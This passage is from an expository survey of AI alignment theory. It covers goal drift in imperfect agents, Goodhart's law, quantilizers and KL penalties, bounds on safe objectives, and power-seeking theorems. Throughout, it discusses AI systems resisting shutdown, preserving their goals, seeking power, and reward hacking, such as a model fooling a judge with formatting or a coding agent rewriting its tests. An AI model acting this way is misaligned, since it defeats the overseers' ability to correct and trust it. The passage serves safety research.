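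An agent that chooses imperfectly can accept a change that causes a large loss, if the loss is far enough in the future to seem negligible today. With a discount factor of γ, a loss of δ at step t counts as γᵗ⁻¹ × δ today. If the agent tolerates losses of up to ε today, it may adopt a new way of choosing actions that loses as much as ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t. This limit grows exponentially with t until it covers everything the agent could lose. A perfect maximiser with the same discount factor would reject the change, because it rejects any loss, however small. The imperfect agent may also accept a change that is very harmful only in rare cases. Tětek and colleagues give an example in which a change does great damage after one particular observation, but the average loss is less than ε.

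Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its users care that little about step 67, they lose at most 0.01 by their own standards. But designers may add a discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. In that case the users care about step 67 as much as step 1, so the loss matters to them.

Tětek and colleagues give limits for the worst case, in which the agent can make any change at any time and no human corrects it. They do not predict that every imperfect agent will deteriorate like this. They also leave out agents that know about their own limitations, which might be more reluctant to change themselves. The result still weakens the expectation that a capable agent will keep its goal. That could help people if the goal was bad, since the agent might stop pursuing it. If the agent started out aligned, the result is a reason to keep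 checking it, because passing a test at the start would not show that it was still aligned many changes later.

### Is a dangerous maximiser computable at all?

Some critics think limited computation rules out the dangerous agent. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the number of possible plans grows too fast for any machine to find the one with the highest utility. A chess game of 60 turns, with about 30 possible moves per turn, has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves. The real world is far less orderly, and an AI system that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to prepare for hurricanes, termites, software bugs and every living person. The solutions would also interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal stops termites, but metal can rust. Heylighen concludes that takeover scenarios based on such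 a system are astronomically implausible.

He is right that no machine can search all these plans, but people can't either, so a system can outdo them without finding the best plan. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best one, he reduced the number he had to examine to fewer than 100. AlphaGo became superhuman at Go while searching only a tiny fraction of the possible games. Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability likewise requires only that a system outperform the best humans at certain tasks.

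Whether an AI system searches more plans than people do matters more than how much of the full range it searches. Suppose a human team considers 100 plans and an AI system considers 100,000, drawn at random from the same enormous range. Both have seen only a tiny fraction of the possible plans, but the chance that the system has the best plan either of them considered is 100,000/100,100, or 99.9%. This assumes that the system can recognise its best plan, and Heylighen's case is stronger on this point. He argues that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in matters such as politics or markets, where nobody has enough reliable information to predict what a plan would do. He accepts that more computation greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as coding. Breaking into a computer is largely a well-structured problem, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt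 worked.

Heylighen also argues that language models avoid the explosion of possibilities by considering only plausible next steps. They learn what is plausible from human writing, which mostly reflects ordinary moral values, so on this argument a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh. This may well be true of that example, but it does not extend to every harmful step. Models can also learn shortcuts from rewards. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents did so with no human writing to guide them, and they did not have to search every possible plan to find a step their designers had not asked for.

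Heylighen himself warns against giving AI agents the ability to copy themselves. If the copies varied, those that spread best would become more common, and they might compete with people for electricity. Natural selection could produce this result without any agent calculating the best plan, so limited computation would not prevent it.

The infeasibility argument is more convincing if the system foresees every countermeasure. A real planner would overlook some of them, some of its attempts would fail, and engineers might catch it. In Carlsmith's analysis, a lower chance of success makes seeking power less attractive. But the engineers cannot foresee everything either, so the outcome depends on how well they monitor the system compared with how well it plans.

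## Limiting how hard a system optimises

Limited computation can keep an agent from finding a harmful plan, but only until the agent gets faster hardware. Designers can also build in a limit that does not depend on hardware. They start with a base distribution, a range of actions they trust, such as those human operators take, and limit how far the system can depart from it. Optimisation pressure is how far the system departs from this distribution in pursuit of its objective.

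### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. For AI, Goodhart's law means that a proxy objective can track what people want under ordinary conditions and stop tracking it once a system optimises for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which studies agents that are part of the world they act on, describes four ways this happens:

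- Regressional: the proxy is an imperfect guide. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a team that plays less well than its height would suggest.
- Extremal: strong optimisation reaches cases unlike any in which the proxy worked.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but changing one does not change the other. Carrying an umbrella does not bring rain.
- Adversarial: some other agent manipulates the proxy.

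Limits on optimisation are mainly a response to extremal Goodhart errors. An electricity company that reduces outages by replacing old equipment stays in the range where fewer outages mean a better grid. If it reduces them by loosening safety thresholds, it leaves that range, and it could not have predicted this from its earlier data. A statistician can correct for regressional errors by assuming that the top scorers were partly lucky. The same correction works for extremal errors only if the statistician's probabilities already cover the strange cases that the optimiser will find.

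### Sampling from the best fraction

A satisficer's threshold does not rule out doctoring the simulator. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the later name of the Singularity Institute), proposed a more precise limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal, which Taylor called a quantilizer:

1. Take a base distribution of actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it.
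2. Rank the actions by their expected utility under the proxy objective.
3. Keep the best fraction q, measured by base probability, and discard the rest.
4. Choose at random among the remaining actions, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With q = 1, the system imitates people. As q approaches zero, it acts more like a maximiser that considers only things people might do.

The remaining actions had a total probability of q, so scaling them up to 1 divides each probability by q. If B(a) is the base probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's, then Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be the harm that a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up gives

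Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(a) × c(a).

Expected harm therefore rises by at most a factor of 1/q. If human operators would rewrite the grid's simulator once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in ten thousand, whereas a maximiser that ranks this action first does it every time. The designers need only believe that harmful actions are rare in the base distribution, without having to identify them.

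A rough version is easy to build. A model of human behaviour proposes 100 actions, and the system takes the one with the highest score. A harmful action can be chosen only if it is among the 100, so it is at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be if the model proposed just one action.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee does better on the proxy. A rule that keeps harm to at most 1/q times the base level, whatever the harm turns out to be, can't make any single action more than 1/q times as likely, because that action might be the only harmful one. Within this limit, a rule does best on the proxy by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as it can, which is what a quantilizer does.

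*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the method in three simple simulations with flawed proxy rewards. A car in a valley had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. A hopping robot was supposed to travel but earned reward for leaning forward. A pinball player could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Agents trained to maximise the proxies exploited all three, for example by leaning the robot forward until it fell over.

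Quantilizers that learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations scored higher than these agents on the designer's true measure in every simulation. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot task, with q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Small samples may be part of the reason, since the best tenth of the 380 recorded pinball games is only 38 games. The results support the claim that quantilizers avoid the worst exploits, but not the claim that they reliably improve on the people they copy.

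### Where the bound gives way

The factor of 1/q applies to a single choice. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps, and at each step human operators take the harmful option 1% of the time, independently of the other steps. They would complete the plan by accident once in a trillion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that makes each choice separately could take the harmful option at all six steps without exceeding the bound at any of them.

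The designers could apply q once, to whole plans, and the chance of completing the harmful plan would then be at most one in ten billion, but the system would be much less useful. Suppose it faces 1,000 unrelated decisions, and the quality of human choices follows a bell curve. Choosing each action from the best 1% raises its quality by about 2.7 standard deviations on average. Choosing a whole sequence from the best 1% of sequences raises the quality of each action by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to decisions with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm for them, assuming the costs are independent. That assumption suits accidents that could happen at any step, but not a plan whose steps are harmful only in combination.

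The base distribution also has to be safe. If 1% of what people do in some situation is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may choose disaster every time. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from, and how anyone would estimate their average error. Developers would probably train a model on records of human behaviour, and such a model is least reliable about rare actions. If people do something once in a billion decisions but the model estimates once in ten thousand, the bound on how often the quantilizer does it is calculated from the model's higher figure.

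A safe base distribution can also contain benefits that the proxy doesn't measure. Suppose a hospital scores nurses' actions by the number of patients seen per hour. Nurses also notice early signs of illness, but the fastest tenth of their actions may include very little of this. Carey proved that a quantilizer has the best worst-case guarantee when there is a ceiling on how much unmeasured good an action can do. With no ceiling and no floor on the unmeasured part, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee. MIRI notes a related problem when ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to be either very good or very bad. People may do well on average because the good offsets the bad, but a quantilizer keeps the harm without the offsetting benefit.

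Setting q is also difficult because lowering it tends to improve the visible results, which encourages developers to lower it again until the system fails, possibly without warning. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when a quantilizing agent could set its own threshold from experience.

Finally, the limit may not carry over if the system builds another system. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* notes that a satisficer may approve of building a maximiser, since a maximiser's results will pass the threshold. A quantilizer has some protection, because it will rarely delegate to a maximiser if people rarely do. But engineers routinely write software that maximises something. If 1% of human solutions to a problem involve such software, q = 0.01 again offers no protection. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its own decision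 rule when it improves itself.

### A penalty for moving away

Designers can replace the sharp cut-off with a penalty that grows as the system moves away from the base distribution. The system chooses its probabilities P(a) to maximise

λ × Σ P(a) × r(a) − Σ P(a) × ln(P(a)/B(a)).

Here r(a) is the proxy reward, and λ sets the optimisation pressure. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when P and B are the same and grows as they separate. At the best choice of P, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so λ × r(a) − ln(P(a)/B(a)) must be equal for all actions. Rearranging this gives

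P(a) is proportional to B(a) × exp(λ × r(a)).

Suppose people choose among an ordinary action, a better one and a harmful one with probabilities 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001. The proxy rewards for these actions are 1, 2 and 10, which badly overrates the harmful one.

| λ | Ordinary action | Better action | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 78.0% | 14.2% | 7.8% |
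| 1 | 9.7% | 2.9% | 87.4% |

The system goes from mostly ordinary to mostly harmful behaviour between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1. Someone who tested it only at λ = 0.2 would have seen a slightly better version of what people already do.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does much better here, taking the better action 99% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Unlike a system with the KL penalty, it uses only the ranking of actions, so it behaves the same whether the proxy overrates the harmful action by a little or a lot. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, gives the formula for the KL penalty, under which the system multiplies the original odds between any two outputs by the exponential of λ times the difference in their proxy rewards. At λ = 1, a difference of 9 multiplies the odds of the harmful action against the ordinary one by about 8,100.

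The penalty for rare actions is also surprisingly small, because it is logarithmic. Always taking an action with a base probability of one in a million incurs a penalty of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. For an action a million times rarer still, the penalty only doubles. Capping the proxy reward in the table at 2 would reduce the harmful action's share at λ = 1 from 87% to 0.2%. However, the designers would have to know where to set the cap, and it would also stop the system from recognising an action that really was worth 10.

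### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues use the KL penalty in their paper on catastrophe from fixed objectives, where they first work out how good an objective must be for a very capable agent to need no limit. They define catastrophe using two reference values. The contemporary value is the best average result from an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designers' wishes. Such an agent acts more or less at random. A randomly programmed robot, for example, falls over and lies there. For a utility company, the contemporary value corresponds to the grid as people run it today. The primordial value is the best average result from an agent that knows its environment perfectly but optimises an objective unrelated to what anyone wants. A superintelligent robot of this kind might rearrange the world beyond recognition. An average outcome counts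 as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two values.

Theorem 1 gives the least information that a proxy objective must contain about people's real preferences for the agent to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × [V × log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) × log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))].

V is the threshold, on a scale where the best possible outcome is worth 1. The baseline b is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. The attainability p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to attain if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. The expression in brackets reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. Dividing by p accounts for the need for alternatives, because if only one outcome in a million turns out to be possible, the designers have to identify roughly a million safe ones.

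With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.001 and an attainability of one in a million, the brackets come to just under 4 bits and the total to about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, about the size of a novel stored as plain text. When a person says which of two outcomes they prefer, the answer conveys at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 million such answers, which a large AI company could afford.

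Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for their coding agent. They suggest that specifying one outcome, a full record of future requests, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of outcomes. But describing an outcome exactly takes far more information than picking out some outcome that is safe, and the formula counts only the second. The total also grows slowly as safe outcomes become rarer, rising from 4 million bits to only 14 million when the baseline drops from one in a thousand to one in a billion.

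Attainability has a much larger effect. If it is one in a trillion, the minimum is 4 trillion bits, which nobody could collect one comparison at a time. Whether the minimum is prohibitive therefore depends mostly on attainability, which nobody has measured for a real system. Even a modest total wouldn't show that a safe objective is within reach, because the theorem gives only a minimum.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a blackout on Tuesday is bad would reveal nothing about a blackout on Wednesday. People and language models generalise much better than this. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of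 attaining some outcome in a group.

They argue that grouping similar outcomes would help little, because similar outcomes tend to be possible in the same circumstances. If so, a group is no easier to attain than any one of its members. But suppose a group contains a million slightly different ways for the grid to run normally, and each possible environment allows exactly one of them. Each outcome then has an attainability of one in a million, while the group is always attainable, and the minimum falls from 4 million bits to 4. Real groups presumably lie between these extremes, so how much the theorem matters in practice depends on how often a system blocked from one good outcome can find another that people would value equally.

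### Goldilocks' Law

The third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents under a KL penalty. However little information a proxy may contain, as long as it is more than none, some proxy and some λ above zero let the agent do better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how good they really are. Some intermediate amount of optimisation pressure is useful, while too much leads to catastrophe and too little brings no improvement.

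The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but a company may not have it. If the three actions in the table are really worth 1, 2 and −10, the average value is 1.09 without optimisation (λ = 0). It falls to 1.05 at λ = 0.2 and to about −8.6 at λ = 1, and no other value of λ does better than λ = 0. The theorem also gives no estimate of how large the improvement from a suitable proxy would be.

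*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because that would require a mathematical statement of what people really want, which would make a proxy unnecessary. Developers can still look for it by experiment when they have a separate way to check results, as with mathematics problems that have known answers. But with a plan to redesign an electricity grid, a blackout might be the first clear sign that they had passed the turning point.

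### When the objective is almost right

A proxy could contain a great deal of information and still be wrong in one place. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models developers who test an agent's values against human values and deploy it if the two disagree on at most a fraction β of possible states. In the paper's example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a collision. An agent that agreed on the first three but valued the collision at 1 would pass a test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the settings.

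If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test whenever β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. Twenty switches have about a million settings, and a proxy that is wrong about only one of them can be catastrophic. Developers who checked 100,000 settings at random would have a 91% chance of missing the error. The test can be looser if people consider many states perfect, because an agent that values even one of those states correctly will not be driven entirely towards the worst outcome.

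In a continuous world, no test of this kind is strict enough, because a proxy can match human values almost everywhere and still have a very narrow spike at the worst possible state. Even an agent that cares about everything people care about can go wrong if it weighs those things differently. For example, a restaurant's agent might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

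These results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the proxy with the narrow spike is not very natural. Marklund and colleagues make a stronger claim, about the average result of optimising a proxy that contains too little information, but it requires stronger assumptions.

Both models concern agents with practically unlimited optimising power, and a narrow spike is much less dangerous when that power is limited. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose the collision at most 100 times as often as human signallers do, however highly it valued the result. A KL penalty also helps here, because values in this model run only from 0 to 1, so no state can become more than exp(λ) times as likely (about 150 times at λ = 5). Cross and colleagues conclude that their results favour designs such as quantilizers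 over relying on training and tests before deployment.

### Limits in current training

Companies already use a KL penalty when they train language models on human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard objective as the learned reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model, often the same model before reinforcement learning began. Here β sets how much each unit of divergence lowers the objective, unlike the error rate in the railway example, and corresponds to 1/λ. The penalty is needed because the learned reward contains errors that the model might otherwise exploit. Early stopping serves a similar purpose by ending training before the model learns to exploit the reward too well.

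Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the penalty's drawbacks and benefits. They trained small Qwen models on school mathematics problems. In one set of runs, a fixed rule checked the answers. In another, a second language model judged them, and the model being trained could fool this judge with extra brackets and formatting tags.

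| Model and source of reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, fixed rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, fixed rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, model as judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, model as judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With a reliable reward, the penalty reduced the share of test problems the smaller model solved by eight percentage points and barely affected the larger model's share. With a judge it could fool, the larger model improved when the penalty was applied and lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems when it wasn't. These results fit Goodhart's law well, though the models are tiny by current standards and only the smaller model's results average several runs.

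Ackermann and colleagues report that some developers, including those of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped the penalty for tasks where a fixed rule determines the reward. This makes sense if the rule captures everything that matters, but a coding agent's tests are also a fixed rule, and the agent can satisfy it perfectly by rewriting the tests.

As an alternative to limiting the distance from a reference model, Ackermann and colleagues also tried penalising solutions whose reward changes sharply when the network changes slightly, on the theory that exploits are often fragile in this way. This penalty beat the KL penalty in all four settings, and reached 67.8% with the larger model and the judge that could be fooled. They warn that the method could fail if a proxy gave high scores to a broad region of wrong answers.

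All these methods act during training, so they don't limit what someone does with the finished model, such as generating a thousand plans and carrying out the highest-scoring one. A quantilizer limits that final choice as well.

### The price of a limit

The cap on harmful actions also applies to good ones. If one human research plan in a trillion would cure a cancer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it on average at most once in ten billion attempts. Marklund and colleagues point out that superintelligence is promising because it could do what people do not know how to do, and a system held close to human behaviour gives up much of that promise. It could still find a new cure by combining many small choices, each only slightly better than a person's, but it could also assemble a harmful plan this way.

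Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges satisficers and quantilizers unlikely to be worthwhile, because they restrict the system's planning everywhere, including where the proxy is fine. It treats limiting the kind of optimisation as more promising. In myopic training, developers do not reward a step for what it makes possible much later. For example, an agent might write tests for a program and then write the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards it for writing easy tests, since the program will then pass. Under myopic training, an overseer rates the tests by how useful they look, so the agent gains nothing from making them easy. In experiments with language models, this prevented such tricks. The report calls myopic training the notable exception among methods that developers have mostly not tried on frontier systems, but warns that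 simple versions could leave an agent unable to plan far ahead.

Marklund and colleagues suggest keeping more of the agent's capability by correcting its objective as it works. The agent could ask its designers about outcomes it is unsure of, and the designers could respond to what they see it do. The paper's first theorem does not apply to such an agent, because the theorem assumes that the designers set the objective permanently before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual correction would be enough to prevent catastrophe.

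## Whether agents that do not maximise still seek power

Designers can correct an agent as it works only if the agent lets them. The usual reason to expect resistance is instrumental convergence, and most arguments for it assume that the agent is a maximiser. In 2022, two computer scientists proved that many agents that settle for a good-enough outcome, or choose partly at random, share the tendency to resist, at least when one counts across all the goals they could have had.

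### The theorem for optimal agents

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, had already proved a version for agents that always act optimally. They start with any reward function, which gives each state of the environment a number, and consider every way of swapping those numbers among the states. If one action keeps open a copy of every option that a second action offers, plus others, the first is optimal for at least as many of the resulting reward functions as the second. Shutdown leaves a single state and staying on usually leaves many, so most reward functions favour staying on. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most favour escaping the ghost, even though few resemble the game's real score. The theorem covers finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and the result about shutdown assumes that the agent optimises its long-run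 average reward.

### Rules that a new goal can redirect

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement that the agent act optimally. In their version, what matters is whether changing the agent's goal can redirect its choice. Let A be a small set of outcomes, B a larger one, and θ the goal parameter, such as a utility function. A decision rule is retargetable from A to B if there is a swap of outcomes, φ, that works for every goal:

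if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φ·θ) > p(A | φ·θ).

Here p(A | θ) is the probability that the rule picks an outcome in A, and φ·θ is the goal after the swap. The proof is by counting. Two different goals remain different after the same swap, so each goal that favours A has its own partner that favours B, and at least as many goals favour B as favour A. If n different swaps work, and no two of them ever produce the same goal, at least n times as many goals favour B as favour A.

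Several of the rules that Turner and Tadepalli cover are far from optimal:

- minimising, in which the agent always picks the outcome with the lowest utility;
- noisy choice, in which an outcome's probability grows exponentially with its utility;
- drawing a fixed number of outcomes at random and taking the best;
- satisficing, if the agent chooses evenly among all outcomes that meet its threshold;
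- quantilizing, if the base distribution gives every outcome the same probability.

The result extends to any rule whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options.

### The six orders

Suppose a grid controller can accept shutdown, which leads to outcome a, or stay on and later pick b or c. There are six ways to assign the utilities 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes. Only the utility of a affects whether the controller stays on, so the six assignments form three pairs, one for each utility a can have. The satisficer in this table accepts any outcome worth 2 or more, and the quantilizer samples from the best half of a uniform base distribution.

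| Utilities of a, b, c | Maximiser stays on | Satisficer stays on | Noisy chooser stays on | Quantilizer stays on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 or 3, 1, 2 | 0% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 2, 3, 1 or 2, 1, 3 | 100% | 50% | 76% | 67% |
| 1, 3, 2 or 1, 2, 3 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Average | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The maximiser stays on in four orders and accepts shutdown in two. The satisficer favours staying on in two orders, is evenly split in four and never favours shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli's example, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, gives the same pattern, although they state in the caption that two-thirds of the orders strictly favour the larger set under every rule. Only a third do for the satisficer, but that is still enough for the theorem because none favour the smaller set.

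The averages are identical because each outcome has each utility equally often across the six orders, so a rule that considers only utilities must pick each outcome a third of the time. Rolling a die to choose among the three outcomes would give the same 67%. If staying on kept 99 outcomes open, the average would be 99% for all these rules, including the die. The theorem thus measures how many outcomes lie on each side, and "seeking power" in this sense requires no drive. The result does depend on what the agent randomises over. Turner and Tadepalli compare driving to a random destination with turning the steering wheel at random. A controller that flipped a coin between shutdown and staying on would show no tendency towards either.

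### Small changes that reverse the result

The satisficer in the table chooses among acceptable outcomes with equal probability, while Simon's house seller takes the first acceptable offer. If the controller works like the seller and always considers shutdown first, it accepts shutdown in the four orders where a is worth at least 2 and stays on in the other two. Its choice now depends on the sequence in which it considers the outcomes as well as on their utilities, so the theorem does not apply. Designers could use this to make shutdown the default whenever it is good enough.

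A quantilizer's base distribution can have a similar effect. Suppose human operators accept shutdown 98% of the time and choose b and c 1% of the time each. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer stays on at most 4% of the time, whatever its goal, because the operators usually accept shutdown. Lowering q to 0.01 strengthens the optimisation and removes this protection. Either rare choice can then fill the whole fraction the quantilizer samples from, so it stays on in the same four orders as the maximiser.

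Whether an agent tends to seek power also depends on whether changing its goal can change which final outcome it pursues or only which immediate action it takes. Turner and Tadepalli consider the opening of Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game, and suppose that four of the player's five possible first moves are fatal. If rewards attach to the moves themselves and the agent picks the move with the highest reward, four-fifths of the possible reward orderings lead to its death, so the counting argument becomes a reason to expect death rather than survival. Myopic training, in which an overseer rates each step, is closer to this case. Turner and Tadepalli regard decision rules of this kind as less concerning but also less useful.

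### Ability and retargetability

An agent must also be able to reach the outcomes that a new goal favours. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards for items cannot make it go elsewhere. A better algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms, one of which holds a sword. The trained agent then stays in the first room if a key there earns more than the sword, but leaves if the two rewards are swapped.

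Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to retarget, since people want methods that work for many tasks. This fits the earlier example of the coding agent, whose goal would have mattered only once it could search six steps ahead. The argument gives a reason to expect power-seeking tendencies to strengthen as agents become more capable, but it rests on reasoning about a video game rather than measurements of real-world agents.

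### Most possible goals and the goals training produces

The theorem gives every swapped version of a goal the same weight, but training does not. Suppose a company trains the controller to rank shutdown first and succeeds 95% of the time. A maximiser would then stay on 5% of the time, even though four of the six orders favour staying on. Turner, Smith and colleagues acknowledge that some versions of a reward function are more likely than others, because designers try to specify good ones, but they reply that it may still be hard to find a version that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

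That reply has some force when the larger set is very large. If shutdown is one of 1,000 outcomes and all the utilities differ, only one in 1,000 possible rankings puts it first, so a goal chosen without regard to shutdown will almost always favour staying on. But training can find rare things, such as accurate predictors. Because goals that favour shutdown are rare, developers have to select for acceptance of shutdown, and whether they can do so reliably is an empirical question.

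The goal a trained system ends up with, if any, may also differ from its reward function. Alexander Turner, who led both papers, has argued that training on a reward need not produce an agent that pursues it. Turner and Tadepalli only speculate that different rewards would instil different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) nevertheless put the chance that unaligned AI wipes out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, unless the field changes course. He did not present his full case for that figure there, and the theorems cannot supply it because they do not give the probability of any particular goal.

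### What random desires favour

Even if an AI system's goals were random, they might not favour the usual list of convergent means. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we draw at random. Every possible world is equally likely to satisfy her, and how much she likes one is independent of how much she likes the others. In a single decision between any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. This is compatible with the six orders because the controller faces two decisions in a row, and staying on lets it pick the better of b and c.

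Gallow does find a bias towards keeping choices open when decisions come in sequence. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, with five prizes in all. If her desires for the prizes all come from the same distribution, the first is her favourite only a fifth of the time, so she waits 80% of the time. Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving desires, for much the same reason. Suppose changing her desires would commit Sia to one outcome, while keeping them would let her choose between two others. Her favourite of the three is one she can get by keeping her desires two times in three. Gallow finds a third bias, towards acts that leave less to chance, because averaging over many uncertain results makes an extremely good expected value less likely.

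These biases all differ from a drive to survive or gain resources. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Most of her possible plans involve playing at least once, so a bias towards further choices makes her more likely to risk her life. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false but contains some truth, and warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". For example, someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

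The bias towards preserving desires has critics too. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so does not fail to take the means to a goal it has. This is a good objection to the claim that changing goals must be irrational, but it is less reassuring about a planner that judges every change by its present utility function, whether or not rationality requires it to.

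### How much power, and over whom

Tarsney partly defends the thesis against Gallow, using a definition of power that does not depend on the agent's goals. One situation gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about everything the other would, and more. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful situation. If the extra options widen its control in every direction, as additional money might, it will almost certainly choose that situation and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

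Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank all of them in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will do. One of his examples works with any number of outcomes, such as ten. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at 8.3% each. An agent that is content with every outcome except one prefers the first option, because it succeeds for certain rather than 91.7% of the time. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11.1%. To predict the choice, an observer has to know whether many or few of the outcomes would satisfy the agent.

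Tarsney's results assume expected utility maximisers, so they do not show that satisficers or quantilizers also tend to seek power. They also concern power in general, which need not come at anyone's expense. If friends ordering pizza would all accept anyone's suggestion, each of them has complete control over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to one another.

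*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) criticises the leading theorems on several grounds, and in a later paper Thorstad asks how much power an agent would seek. A controller that ignores a shutdown command for ten minutes and one that disables every power station's off switch both keep options open, but only the second comes close to causing a catastrophe. He argues that disaster requires an agent that puts far too little weight on the harm of disempowering people, or values something else so much that it outweighs that harm. A smaller error, such as slightly overvaluing green tea, also makes an agent misaligned but gives it no reason to take over the world.

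Tarsney replies that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. This answers Gallow's point about likelihood better than it answers Thorstad's point about degree. The 50% would have to apply to seeking power over humanity when failure would have bad consequences, and Tarsney leaves calculating that probability to future research.

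### Which designs escape

A system that copies a fixed record of human behaviour has no goal parameter to change, so the counting argument gives no reason to expect it to resist shutdown. A faithful copy will accept shutdown if the people in the record always did, but it may resist if they refused to give up their positions. The counting argument may still apply to a language model that imitates different characters on request, because a new prompt can give it a new aim.

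Predictors avoid the argument for power-seeking for a different reason, provided that nothing selects their outputs for what those outputs cause. Under consequence-invariant training, swapping which future events are good or bad does not change the training, so it gives no reason for the forecasts to change. This no longer holds when a scaffold uses the forecasts to choose actions for a user's goal, because a new goal can then redirect the combined system even though the predictor is the same.

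Satisficing and noisy choice do not by themselves prevent an agent from seeking power. A designer who wants a satisficer to accept shutdown has to build that preference into its goal or make shutdown the default. A quantilizer needs a base distribution in which people usually accept shutdown, and a q large enough that the quantilizer usually accepts it too.

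## Measuring goal pursuit and inconsistent failure in current models

Companies did not build current language models as satisficers or quantilizers, so the theorems do not show how closely these models resemble the rational agent. Researchers have tried to measure how much a model's behaviour serves a goal, and whether its failures follow a pattern or vary between runs.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

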